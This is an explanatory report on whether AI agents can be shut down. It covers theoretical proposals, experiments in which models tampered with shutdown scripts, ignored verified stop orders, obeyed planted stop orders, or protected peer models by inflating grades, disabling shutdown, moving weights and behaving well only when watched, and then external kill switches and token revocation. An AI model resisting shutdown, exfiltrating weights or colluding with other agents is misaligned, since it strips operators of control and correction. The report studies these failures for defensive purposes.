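Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose an interruption forces the robot into a poor action. Sarsa includes that action in its estimate, so the step that led to the interruption looks worse. Q-learning uses the best action available, whatever the robot did, so the forced action does not lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa needs a simple modification to be safely interruptible.

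One condition is that the interruption must override the robot's own choice of action. If a human instead picks up the robot and carries it indoors, even Q-learning will treat this as a consequence of going outside. Another condition is that the agent must keep exploring every situation, so early in training, pressing the button must sometimes have no effect. The probability that the button works can rise towards certainty as learning continues.

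This result is valuable for designing training but of limited use for stopping an agent. The proof assumes that the interruption can override the agent, which is the ability an operator needs when an agent is out of control. The proof also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted, but a language model can learn about shutdown by reading about it, even if it has never been interrupted.

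### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley considers an agent that knows about its shutdown button and can plan around it. The problem is to design the agent so that it shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The ban on causing the press matters because an agent that valued shutdown too highly might misbehave to get switched off.

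His first theorem is that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent a press. Suppose the agent values the outcome at 10 if the button stays unpressed and at 4 if someone presses it. If the agent leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 50% and the expected value is 7. Lowering the chance to 10% raises the expected value to 9.4, and raising the chance to 90% reduces it to 4.6. The agent therefore interferes to prevent a press. If the two values were reversed, it would try to cause one.

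The second theorem, as Benavoli and colleagues summarise it, is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference. A useful coding agent has to distinguish good repairs from bad ones and finished work from unfinished work. It would be a strange coincidence if the agent always valued stopping at two o'clock exactly as much as running until six.

The first theorem rests on six assumptions. Five are fairly standard requirements of consistent choice, such as that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

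Thorstad disputes this sixth assumption with an example about his dog. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but he drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once someone asks it to. The agent might conclude from the request that continuing would do harm, as in the off-switch game, or it might simply care about respecting the request.

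This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorems make resistance inevitable, but an agent only behaves like the dog if it cares about what its operator wants. Thorstad argues that people who predict catastrophe must show that agents won't care. An operator who relies on an agent's obedience must likewise show that the agent will care, but in *ShutdownMod*'s tests some models kept working even after verifying that the order was genuine.

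### Agents with no preference about running longer

Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. He would train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until it shuts down. The coding agent would prefer a one-hour run that repairs three tests to one that repairs two, but would have no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run.

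Having no preference between two things is different from valuing them equally. If the agent valued a short run and a long run equally, the chance to repair one more test in the long run would make it prefer the long run, and it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown. If it had no preference between runs of different lengths, the extra test would not create one.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in gridworlds, simple computer games played on a grid of squares. By Thorstad's account, the agents moved around collecting coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. The training reward encouraged them to vary the length of their games and to collect as many coins as possible within each length. The researchers scored the results on two measures:

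neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

usefulness = Σ Pr(length) × (coins expected at that length ÷ the most that any strategy could expect at that length)

Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0. The maximum for usefulness is also 1, and the trained agents scored close to 1 on both measures.

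These scores show that training can remove a preference for running longer in a very simple setting, but not that the agents would stop when ordered to. An agent that chooses between two lengths at random still presses the delay button in half of its games.

Thorstad's main objection is that a neutral agent gives up too much. Suppose a short game allows one coin and a long game 100. An agent that always extends the game collects 100 coins, while a neutral agent collects 50.5 on average, yet both score perfectly on usefulness because each game is scored only against others of the same length. Thorstad compares this to arguing that you should not pay your taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would be better off with the money. That argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary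 sense.

How serious this drawback is depends on who should decide how long the agent runs. If the operator sets the length and the agent cannot change it, the agent loses nothing by being neutral, and many operators would not want a coding agent to extend its own run anyway. But they would want it to clear some space before its server ran out of storage and crashed. An agent with no preference about how long it runs may have no reason to prevent such accidents, so a designer would have to distinguish them from deliberate shutdowns.

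### Putting the stop order first

Benavoli and colleagues propose a more direct solution, which is to rank compliance with a stop order above everything else the agent values. The agent ranks stopping highest if the human has ordered a stop, and staying on highest if she has not. This gives it no reason to block a shutdown or to cause one.

A simple version would give the agent a large bonus for obeying a shutdown order, on top of the value of its work. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each remaining task is worth 40. An agent with three tasks left could earn 120 by ignoring the order and only 100 by stopping. A longer list of tasks could outweigh any larger finite bonus. An infinite bonus would always outweigh the tasks, but the agent would then value good and bad work equally, since infinity plus 40 equals infinity plus 80.

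Benavoli and colleagues avoid this with a lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The agent compares its options on compliance first, and on the value of the work only if they tie. With a shutdown order in force, stopping scores (1, 0) and finishing the three tasks scores (0, 120), so the agent stops. With no shutdown order in force, it stays on and picks the most valuable work. No amount of work can outweigh a shutdown order, so the ranking violates the Archimedean property, the usual assumption that enough small gains can add up to more than any large one.

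Getting such a ranking into a real model is harder. If the training examples do not record whether anyone had ordered a stop, the model will learn whichever preference is more common in them and apply it whether or not it has been told to stop. Benavoli and colleagues therefore think it makes more sense to build the priority into the agent and have it learn only the value of its work from examples, but they leave how to do this to future work.

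Absolute rules also tend to fail under uncertainty. A robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a stop order is much clearer than such a rule and that designers can plan for its consequences. When someone switches off an aircraft's autopilot, a qualified pilot takes over. If no human is available, the surrounding system must be able to reach a safe state by itself.

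Much of the safety then depends on whatever takes over from the agent. Suppose the coding agent is halfway through moving billing records to a new database when the order to shut down arrives. Finishing the move would be useful, but the agent ranks that below obeying, so it stops and may leave the records split between the old database and the new one. The databases need to have been built to recover from this.

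The priority also does not determine which orders are valid. A forged order that the agent accepted would override its work as completely as a genuine one, which would be dangerous in an agent like the one that deleted its own files for a stranger. The model takes the human's order as given, so it does not cover an agent that prevents the human from issuing the order, for example by switching off an alarm. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they have not modelled decisions over time, and that an agent might accept a loss now to control its shutdown button later.

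### What design can add to an external stop

Good design could still make shutdowns much easier. An agent that accepts being shut down can leave its work in order, and external controls are more likely to work on an agent that is not trying to defeat them.

But the proofs all assume an agent whose preferences or learning method the designer has specified. The developer of a large language model starts with training data and a set of weights, and would have to show that the finished model has the right preferences even in situations its training did not cover. Training can also produce tendencies that nobody intended, as it did when OpenAI's research model became more likely to use improvised channels between agents. Perez concludes from his review of the literature that engineers have made real progress on shutdown resistance but have not found a robust solution.

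Even a model that always accepted being shut down would be only one part of an agent, and the other parts could keep running without it. An organisation attacked by AI agents, as Hugging Face was in July, also has no control over how someone else trained them.

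## Whether current models obey an order to stop

Nobody can yet prove how a language model will react to a stop order, so researchers test it. They give a model a task, order it to stop before it has finished, and count how often it carries on. In a large recent study, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI carried on in about 1% of tests or fewer when they could check that the order was genuine. Two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, carried on in 8% to 12% of tests in one setting. In earlier experiments with a different kind of task, the rate was as high as 97%.

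### Palisade's experiments

The 97% figure comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) tested thirteen models in more than 100,000 runs.

Each model had to solve a few easy arithmetic problems in a sandbox, using a command to fetch each new problem. After the first few, it received a warning that using the command again would shut down the machine. The model could run the command and lose the chance to finish, or it could tamper with the shutdown mechanism. Palisade counted only successful tampering as resistance.

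In 100 early runs by Palisade Research that did not mention shutdown beforehand, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the shutdown mechanism 79 times. A model might reasonably treat an unexplained shutdown as an obstacle to its task, so Palisade also ran versions that told the model in advance to allow the shutdown. With that instruction, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied in every early run, while OpenAI's o4-mini tampered with the mechanism in 23% of runs under one version of the instruction.

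Among models explicitly told not to interfere with shutdown, the highest rate of tampering was 97% (95% confidence interval 96% to 98%). The interval is narrow because there were many runs, but it describes only the combination of model and wording with the most tampering. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also tampered in some runs.

Making the instruction to allow shutdown clearer and firmer changed the results, and so did moving it to the system prompt. Developers use the system prompt for standing instructions, and the model reads it before any message from the user. OpenAI trains its models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's. Yet Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt. A company that puts its stop rule there to give it more weight could make models less likely to obey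 it.

### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that the models were confused about their priorities. The instructions told them to solve all the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, without making it clear enough which came first. The researchers built a similar test and varied the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

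| What the instructions said | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning arrives | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it | 100% |

The test counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including looking around first or trying to save answers, so the 7% does not mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs. When the researchers moved the shutdown to after the task, Gemini complied every time, even with the original instructions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every run with the clarified instructions and in every run with the later shutdown.

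Gemini's written reasoning supports this explanation. In the version with the 84% result, the model wrote that it needed to finish the task or at least keep its progress every time it failed to comply. In 89% of those failures, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player would probably assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

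One reader objected that the original instructions were not very ambiguous, since a student who had agreed to hand over a pen if asked during a maths quiz would not normally hide it. Another argued that the model's reasoning was the instrumental convergence that theorists had predicted. An operator can write an instruction against this particular behaviour, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance.

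One of the DeepMind researchers replied that it matters a lot whether a goal comes from the instructions or from the model itself. If the goal comes from the instructions, adding a rule that takes priority may be enough to control it.

Palisade's researchers accept much of this. They agree that the models were mostly trying to complete the task, and deny having claimed that a general wish to survive explained the results. But they found that some models still tampered when instructed that shutdown took priority over everything else. They also point out that someone who tries enough wordings can probably find one that removes any given behaviour. They found the resistance on roughly their second attempt, which suggests that it was not hard to produce.

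A small replication fits both accounts. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety training, o4-mini tampered with the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. The project tested only one model, and 100 runs could easily miss a behaviour that occurs once in several hundred.

Later work at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about more elaborate experiments, in which models had used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down*, reports that the prompts in those experiments often stressed how important the model's goal was. Without that language, scheming fell to almost nothing, and the researchers found that companies almost never use such language.

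DeepMind's explanation for Palisade's results is convincing about the models' motive, but an operator needs the agent to stop whatever its motive. Every operator should tell the agent that a shutdown takes priority over its task, because doing so takes little effort and worked in most of these tests. But this is only another instruction, and these experiments don't show whether a different model in a different job would follow it.

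### How ShutdownMod tests a model

Palisade's task was unusual enough that models suspected a trick. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), which Thornley helped write, instead takes a record of an agent doing ordinary work, cuts it short, inserts an order to stop and asks a model what it would do next. Researchers can therefore turn almost any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test.

The study uses real bugs in public software (SWE-bench Verified), difficult command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2), and recorded conversations between developers and coding agents (SWE-chat). Seven models each faced 50 tasks or conversations from each of these three sets, with each of six kinds of request inserted at each of ten positions, for a total of 63,000 planned tests.

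All six requests told the agent to stop. They were a plain order, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident that needed the agent's resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget (its allowance of text to read and write).

In the main tests, a model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the order's signature. The instructions gave it a fingerprint of the trusted operator's key, and a separate program checked the signature, so the model could not convincingly fake the result. The check was optional, and a model that stopped at once without it counted as compliant.

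The study counts a response as non-compliant if the model postpones, refuses or tries to continue the task. The rates were:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | less than 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
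| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench was about thirteen times its rate on SWE-bench, so a test on one kind of work does not reliably predict the rate on another. The three sets also used different reply formats and scoring rules, which may account for part of the difference.

The table leaves out replies that neither stopped nor carried on, such as empty or badly formatted ones. These made up 2.4% of replies on SWE-bench, 6.0% on Terminal-Bench and 1.9% in the developer conversations. An operator waiting for an agent to confirm that it has stopped would have to treat them as failures too. Including them brings the failure rate on Terminal-Bench to nearly 10%, and raises DeepSeek's failures from 8.5% to 28.5% of its tests.

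### When and why models carried on

Compliance varied considerably with the wording of the order. Qwen failed to comply with 27% of the production-incident orders on Terminal-Bench but 2% of the cancellations. Across all seven models, cancellations had the lowest rate of noncompliance in every set of tasks, between 0.3% and 1.1%. Agents may be more likely to stop when nobody wants the work any more, but the orders differed in several ways and the study did not isolate the cause.

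The timing of the order had no consistent effect. On SWE-bench, the rate rose from 0.3% for orders near the start of the record to 1.2% for orders near the end, partly because some models said they had almost finished. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% near the end. Qwen's rate there fell from 22% to 3%, mainly because it became less likely to dismiss the order as suspicious. The rate hardly changed over the course of the developer conversations.

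A separate model classified the reasons that models gave for not stopping. In 39% of non-compliant replies on Terminal-Bench, the model called the order suspicious. Most of these replies came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check in those cases. In another 22%, the model put the task first. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant replies gave no reason, and in 14% the model claimed that the work was nearly done. A few models took the token-budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour.

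Some models carried on even after a successful signature check, so doubt about the sender cannot explain every case. Among cases where the model had verified the order, Qwen carried on in 5.4% of developer conversations and DeepSeek in 4.0% of those on Terminal-Bench. In one test, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted its finished repair.

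In the developer conversations, 61% of non-compliant replies came after the model had successfully verified the order. Models verified 74% of all orders in those conversations, so a large share of any group of replies would follow verification. Most of the non-compliant replies after a successful check asked for a delay rather than refusing outright.

Some of the non-compliant replies were probably mistakes in using the controls. In 18.5% of those with a classified reason, the model accepted the order but chose the command for postponing it. After the plain order to stop, the share was 46%. Almost all of the non-compliance with that order came from Qwen, so its 18% non-compliance rate for plain orders includes many cases in which it had apparently agreed to stop.

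A monitor that checked only for explicit refusals would have missed most of the failures to stop on the two coding benchmarks. Most non-compliant models simply issued another command for the task. Only 17% of non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench used the commands for postponing or refusing.

### Genuine orders and false ones

An agent that obeys any text telling it to stop is easy to sabotage, because anyone who can add text to a file it reads can insert an order to halt. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection, and companies train models to ignore the injected instructions. That training may also lead a model to ignore a stop order from its real operator.

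*ShutdownMod* measured both errors in runs without a signature check. In one set of runs, genuine orders arrived as plain text. In the other, the researchers planted the overseer's emergency halt inside data the agent read during its task, such as spreadsheets, program code and database results. They tried 32 planted orders on each model.

The study compares these runs with the main ones, but it counts replies that neither stop nor refuse as non-compliant only when there is no signature check. The table below counts every reply that was not a stop as a failure in both sets of runs. All the figures are for Terminal-Bench:

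| Model | Genuine orders that failed, with a signature check available | Genuine orders that failed, without one | Planted orders obeyed, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
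| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Without a check, the models that obeyed the most genuine orders also tended to obey the most false ones. Qwen ignored every planted false order, but also nearly half of the genuine ones. Gemini obeyed 96% of the genuine orders and 81% of the false ones. DeepSeek came closest to obeying all the genuine orders and none of the false ones.

Six of the seven models were more likely to obey genuine orders to stop when a check was available. The seventh, DeepSeek, did much worse with the check. In a fifth of those tests, it neither stopped nor carried on, perhaps because the extra commands gave it more ways to format a reply wrongly.

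The trade-off may be less severe than the table suggests, because the genuine orders used six different wordings and the planted ones used only the overseer's halt. With that wording and no signature check, Fable 5 obeyed 96% of the genuine orders and only one of the 32 planted ones. DeepSeek and Kimi obeyed every genuine order with that wording and five of the planted ones. Where the text appeared evidently had some effect on whether these models obeyed. However, each model received only about 50 genuine and 32 planted orders, and the models might have obeyed a better forgery.

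Fable 5 failed mostly when the order was worded in other ways. It kept working after 70% of the token-budget warnings on Terminal-Bench but after only 2% on SWE-bench. An operator who wants an agent to stop should therefore avoid phrasing the order as a shortage of time or money.

The study also does not show that a signature check protects against forgeries, because every signature that a model checked in the two benchmarks was valid. The check also gives no protection when a model skips it. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped almost every time but verified only 7% of the orders on Terminal-Bench and 15% on SWE-bench. It would be safer for the harness to check every order's signature before the model reads the order, so that the check does not depend on the model.

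In a smaller test without signatures, 19 models each received a plain order to stop during 50 SWE-bench tasks. Fifteen failed to comply in 10% of cases or fewer, including seven that complied every time. Qwen 3.5 9B failed in 78% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 44%. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 complied every time, so a good result for one of a company's models is weak evidence about its others.

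### Agents that have to stop other agents

Some companies now use one agent to supervise others, so a shutdown may depend on one model reporting honestly on another. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at two University of California campuses tested whether models could do this. They gave one model, the "critic", a routine job at a fictional company. Doing the job properly would lead to the shutdown of another model, the "peer".

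In some scenarios, the critic had to grade the peer's work, and a low grade meant the peer would be shut down. In others, it managed files, including the peer's weights, on a server due for closure. The critic had no instructions to protect the peer. It learned about their relationship from company files or its stored memory, which *Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes in detail. The researchers varied this history, giving a good peer a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1.

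The researchers looked for four kinds of misconduct by the critic: inflating grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism, moving weights to another server, and behaving properly only when it believed it was being watched. They measured grade inflation against a baseline so that ordinary marking errors would not count as protecting a peer. They also compared results across the different trust scores, since a merely careless critic should treat good and bad peers alike.

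All seven models that Kahn lists protected peers to some extent, even bad ones, but they protected trusted peers more. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly, calling the shutdown unethical and refusing to do the job, which at least lets an operator know the order has failed.

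Models also treated their own shutdown differently when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs with a peer and 1% without one. The researchers repeated the file scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two harnesses that companies use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved the weights there too.

The replication tested five of the models. Its main text reports 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, but its appendix reports 100. In most scenarios it confirmed that critics protected trusted peers more, but the rates were less stable. Those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while some of Gemini 3 Flash's were more than 20 points away. Potter's team also got different results when it repeated its own Gemini 3 Flash tests with the same setup, possibly because Google had changed the model.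 A shutdown test can therefore go out of date without the operator knowing.

In the replication, researchers also replaced the peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade, and the models protected the human about as much as they had protected the peer. This suggests a simpler explanation than loyalty between machines. The models may have learned to avoid harming others and applied the lesson too broadly. Song told Kahn that her team does not know the cause, and the team's paper lists role-playing and imitation of the training data among the possible explanations.

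Asking models to think for longer made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more, but it made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protect them less. In almost all the runs in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it acknowledged in its reasoning that the action conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification. Better instructions may therefore help less here than in DeepMind's test, where the model was unsure which instruction took priority.

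Safety training may also change the form of the behaviour without removing it. The replication tested three successive training stages of OLMo-3-7B, a small model whose developers publish its checkpoints. The rates for the four kinds of misconduct summed to 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points at the three stages. A developer who tested only for moving weights would have seen an improvement, because that rate fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but the rate for behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%.

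The scenarios have an obvious weakness: they show the model a trust score and a threatened shutdown, which makes them resemble a story about whether to save a colleague. Few companies would describe one agent to another that way. But agents in the July attack shared information and helped each other without any such prompting, so it would be unwise to dismiss the results. An operator should not use one agent's report as the only trigger for shutting down another, or rely on the reporting agent to carry out the shutdown.

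### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The usual worry is that it will obey while watched and resist later, making it look safer than it is. DeepMind's version of Palisade's experiment seems to have had the opposite bias. Gemini sometimes interfered because it took the shutdown for a puzzle, and it might have been more obedient in real work.

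*ShutdownMod* tried to measure how artificial its tests looked. Two other models read the transcripts and estimated the probability that each came from an evaluation. When the transcripts ended before the stop order, the estimates averaged 0.97 for the Terminal-Bench records and 0.43 for the developer conversations. The developer conversations looked fairly realistic up to that point, but including the order and the response raised their average to 0.79.

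The score of 0.79 is less bad than it looks, because the judges tended to rate even real use as a test. They gave an average of 0.81 to a separate collection of transcripts from real use. The scores also measure only how the transcripts looked to outside readers, not whether the model under test suspected anything or changed its behaviour.

Recorded conversations make tests more realistic, but they also have drawbacks. Another model may have written the history that the tested model receives. The researchers block any commands the tested model tries to run, so it gets no feedback on the consequences of carrying on. It also has only a reply or two in which to decide whether to stop. In real work, it might obey a second order, or it might spend the next hour trying to get round the first.

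*ShutdownMod* also always delivers the order to stop, so it does not test whether an agent would prevent the order from being sent, for example by persuading its operator not to send it or by disabling the alarm that would have prompted it. The models were pursuing goals given in their instructions, so the results do not cover a model that has acquired a harmful goal in training.

### Why these are not escape rates

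A non-compliance rate is the share of test runs in which a model does not stop when ordered to. It measures how one version of a model behaves with particular orders, tasks and tools. The overall rates in *ShutdownMod* weight six wordings of the order equally, though no real operator would use them equally often. A company that only cancels tasks would want the rate for cancellations.

Whether a model obeys an order to stop doesn't by itself determine whether a deployed system keeps running. An operator can kill the harness even if the model refuses to stop, and a scheduled job can keep running after the model agrees to. In the main tests, a model only had to reply in the right format to count as stopping, and no live process ended.

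The chance that an order stops every copy of a model also depends on how many are running. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of ignoring the order, independently of the others. With 1,200 copies, roughly the number of agents in the July incident, the chance that at least one carries on is about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70). Copies of the same model in similar situations will probably act alike more often than this calculation assumes. That would make it more likely that every copy stops, but also that a large number ignore the order at once.

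## Stopping an agent without its cooperation

An operator who cannot count on an agent to obey can use an external stop, such as killing its process, refusing its calls to the model or revoking its credentials. Most of these stops can take effect within seconds. But a revoked credential may keep working for an hour, and the features that help agents recover from crashes can also restart them after a shutdown. Companies began selling AI "kill switches" in 2026, though nobody seems to have published an independent test of the three best-known ones.

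### Six external stops

The most direct way to stop an agent is to end the process running its harness. An operating system can usually send a program a request to exit or end it by force, and the program can ignore only the request. Forcing the harness to end normally takes less than a second, but programs it launched may keep running. If the billing agent had started a script to delete old records, for example, the script could continue deleting them. An operator can prevent this by running the agent and everything it launches inside one container, a walled-off part of a server that can be shut down as a unit. Both the company using the agent and its cloud operator can stop the agent this way.

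A gentler method is to halt the harness through its own controls, so that it stops calling the model for further actions. For example, Notion's *Update agent status* describes a setting that lets an administrator pause one agent and stop the events that normally start it. The harness can save its work before halting, but it may check for the instruction to halt only between actions, so a long command can delay the stop. The method also relies on the harness working properly, which is a poor assumption if the agent can edit the harness's code or settings.

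The provider can cut an agent off from its model by closing the account, or the company can block the agent's calls at a gateway, a server through which it routes them. Either method takes effect at the next call. The agent then gets no new decisions from that model, but the last command it issued keeps running. A gateway can't block calls from a harness that contacts the provider directly.

Revoking a credential shuts the agent out of whatever the credential opens, even if the harness keeps running. Whoever issued the credential controls its revocation, which can take from a moment to several hours. If several agents share one key, revoking it cuts them all off. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should give each agent workload its own identity, so that they can limit or revoke its access separately.

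A company can also block tool calls at a gateway. MintMCP's *Operational controls* describes a single switch that rejects every tool call passing through the gateway, including calls that people make. Existing sessions fail at their next request. But commands that an agent runs on its own server may not pass through the gateway. If the billing agent had a database password and a command line, it could keep deleting records.

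Cutting off an agent's computing power works even if the agent has taken control of its operating system. A cloud operator can usually shut down a rented server within a minute or so, and cutting the electricity is faster. But either method also stops everything else running on the equipment, and misses any part of the agent that runs elsewhere.

These stops miss different things, so combining them makes sense. For the billing agent, an engineer could stop the container, revoke the database password and block the agent's calls to the model. The script could then do more damage only if it kept running after the container stopped and had another way into the database.

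### How stopped work starts again

Operators normally want software to recover from failures without help. A supervisor program restarts a process that has crashed, and many cloud services keep a fixed number of copies running and replace any that disappear. Both treat a deliberate kill as a crash. If an engineer kills the billing agent without first turning off these features, a new copy may be running a few seconds later.

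Some new designs for agent platforms make recovery more thorough. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) separates an agent's identity from the process running it, so the agent can restart or move to another machine without losing its authority. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends storing each task's state outside the agent doing it, so that another agent or a different model can pick up the task.

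These are sensible precautions against a crash, but they mean killing the process removes only the part the platform can easily replace. The operator also has to withdraw the identity's authority and cancel the task. If the company's harness can fall back on a second model provider, the company also has to block the agent at every provider where it has an account.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) found that scheduled tasks also persist when someone suspends an agent's session and resumes it, but the session's permission mode does not carry over. An operator who had restricted an agent before suspending it could therefore get the scheduled tasks back without the restriction.

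*Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents across cloud servers and personal devices, reports a small experiment on whether replacing a device's credential stops queued commands. The researchers queued a command for an Android device in six pairs of runs. In one run of each pair the device kept a valid credential, and in the other the server had replaced it. All six commands completed within about 11 seconds when the credential was valid, and none did when it had been replaced.

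The device also stopped trying to synchronise after the server rejected its credential, whereas it would have kept retrying after an ordinary network fault. But the command was still in the queue and could run once someone reconnected the device. Each command expired after two minutes, which limited the risk. If commands last for days, someone has to empty the queue before restoring access, or the agent's old commands may run after the emergency is over.

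Work that the agent has handed to others is harder to stop. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) notes that an agent may end while its tool calls are still running and its helpers still hold credentials. It recommends cancelling the calls, revoking the credentials and recording a plan for any call that can't be cancelled. Lu adds that other agents may already have started new work based on the stopped agent's saved instructions, and that work may need to be stopped too.

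If a minute's delay is safe, the operator should therefore turn off restarts and schedules before ending any process. If it is not, the operator should end the processes at once and expect to have to end them again.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

Agents often use access tokens, temporary credentials that a login service issues. A service that receives a token can quickly check its signature and expiry time without contacting the login service. However, *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that these checks cannot show whether anyone has revoked the token since it was issued.

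Suppose the billing agent receives a 60-minute token at 02:00, and an engineer revokes it at 02:10. The database never checks for revocation, so it accepts the token until 03:00, and the agent can keep deleting records for 50 minutes after the revocation. If the engineer had revoked the token just after 02:00, the delay would have been almost an hour, long enough for about 160 actions at the average rate of the July attack.

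If the order is equally likely to come at any point in the token's life, the average delay is 30 minutes. It is longer for a group, because the operator has to wait for the last token to expire:

average wait for the last token = token lifetime × *n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of agents, and the formula assumes that their tokens started at unrelated times. For ten agents with 60-minute tokens, the average wait is about 55 minutes. For 1,200 agents, it is almost exactly an hour.

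Some products work much like this example. Okta, which sells identity software, says that an administrator has to disable an agent's record, its linked application and its authorisation server to stop the agent from getting new tokens. The agent's existing tokens stay valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. A table in GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle* shows that even permanently revoking an agent leaves its existing tokens valid until they expire.

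By contrast, Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection* says that revocation immediately cuts off access to the company's agent tools. However, a user whose connection has been revoked can reconnect unless the administrator revokes the whole client application.

An agent can also use one token to get another. If the billing agent had used its token at 02:55 to obtain another 60-minute token, and the issuer didn't tie the second to the first, the agent would keep some access until 03:55. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem and a related one, in which a job checks the token only when it starts. The paper's proposed system treats revocation as closing only one path. It lists any other token, job or accepted operation as open or unknown until there is evidence that it has ended.

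*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) called revocation down such chains a "largely unsolved" problem, particularly when agents can pass on tokens that services check offline. The paper is a year old, but the products above suggest that companies have not yet solved even the simpler case of a single token.

### Shorter lifetimes or constant checks

There are several ways to shorten the delay, and each has a price:

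| Arrangement | Longest delay after the order | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, no check for revocation | 60 minutes | The delay itself |
| 5-minute token, no check for revocation | 5 minutes | Twelve renewals an hour for each agent |
| Check with the issuer at every request | Until the next request | An extra network step each time |
| Check, but accept an answer up to one minute old | 1 minute | Less traffic, in exchange for the short delay |

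*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a token lifetime of about five minutes. With 1,200 agents, that would mean 14,400 renewals an hour, or four a second, which a login service should be able to handle. The larger drawback is that the agents would depend more on the service. If it failed for ten minutes, every agent with a five-minute token would lose access, while only about one in six would if tokens lasted 60 minutes.

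Short token lifetimes also help only if they are enforced. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found that A2A, a protocol that agents use to communicate, did not enforce expiry, and that its tokens sometimes stayed valid for hours. The login service also has to stop renewing the agent's token after the shutdown order. Otherwise the agent can keep its access indefinitely, however short each token's lifetime.

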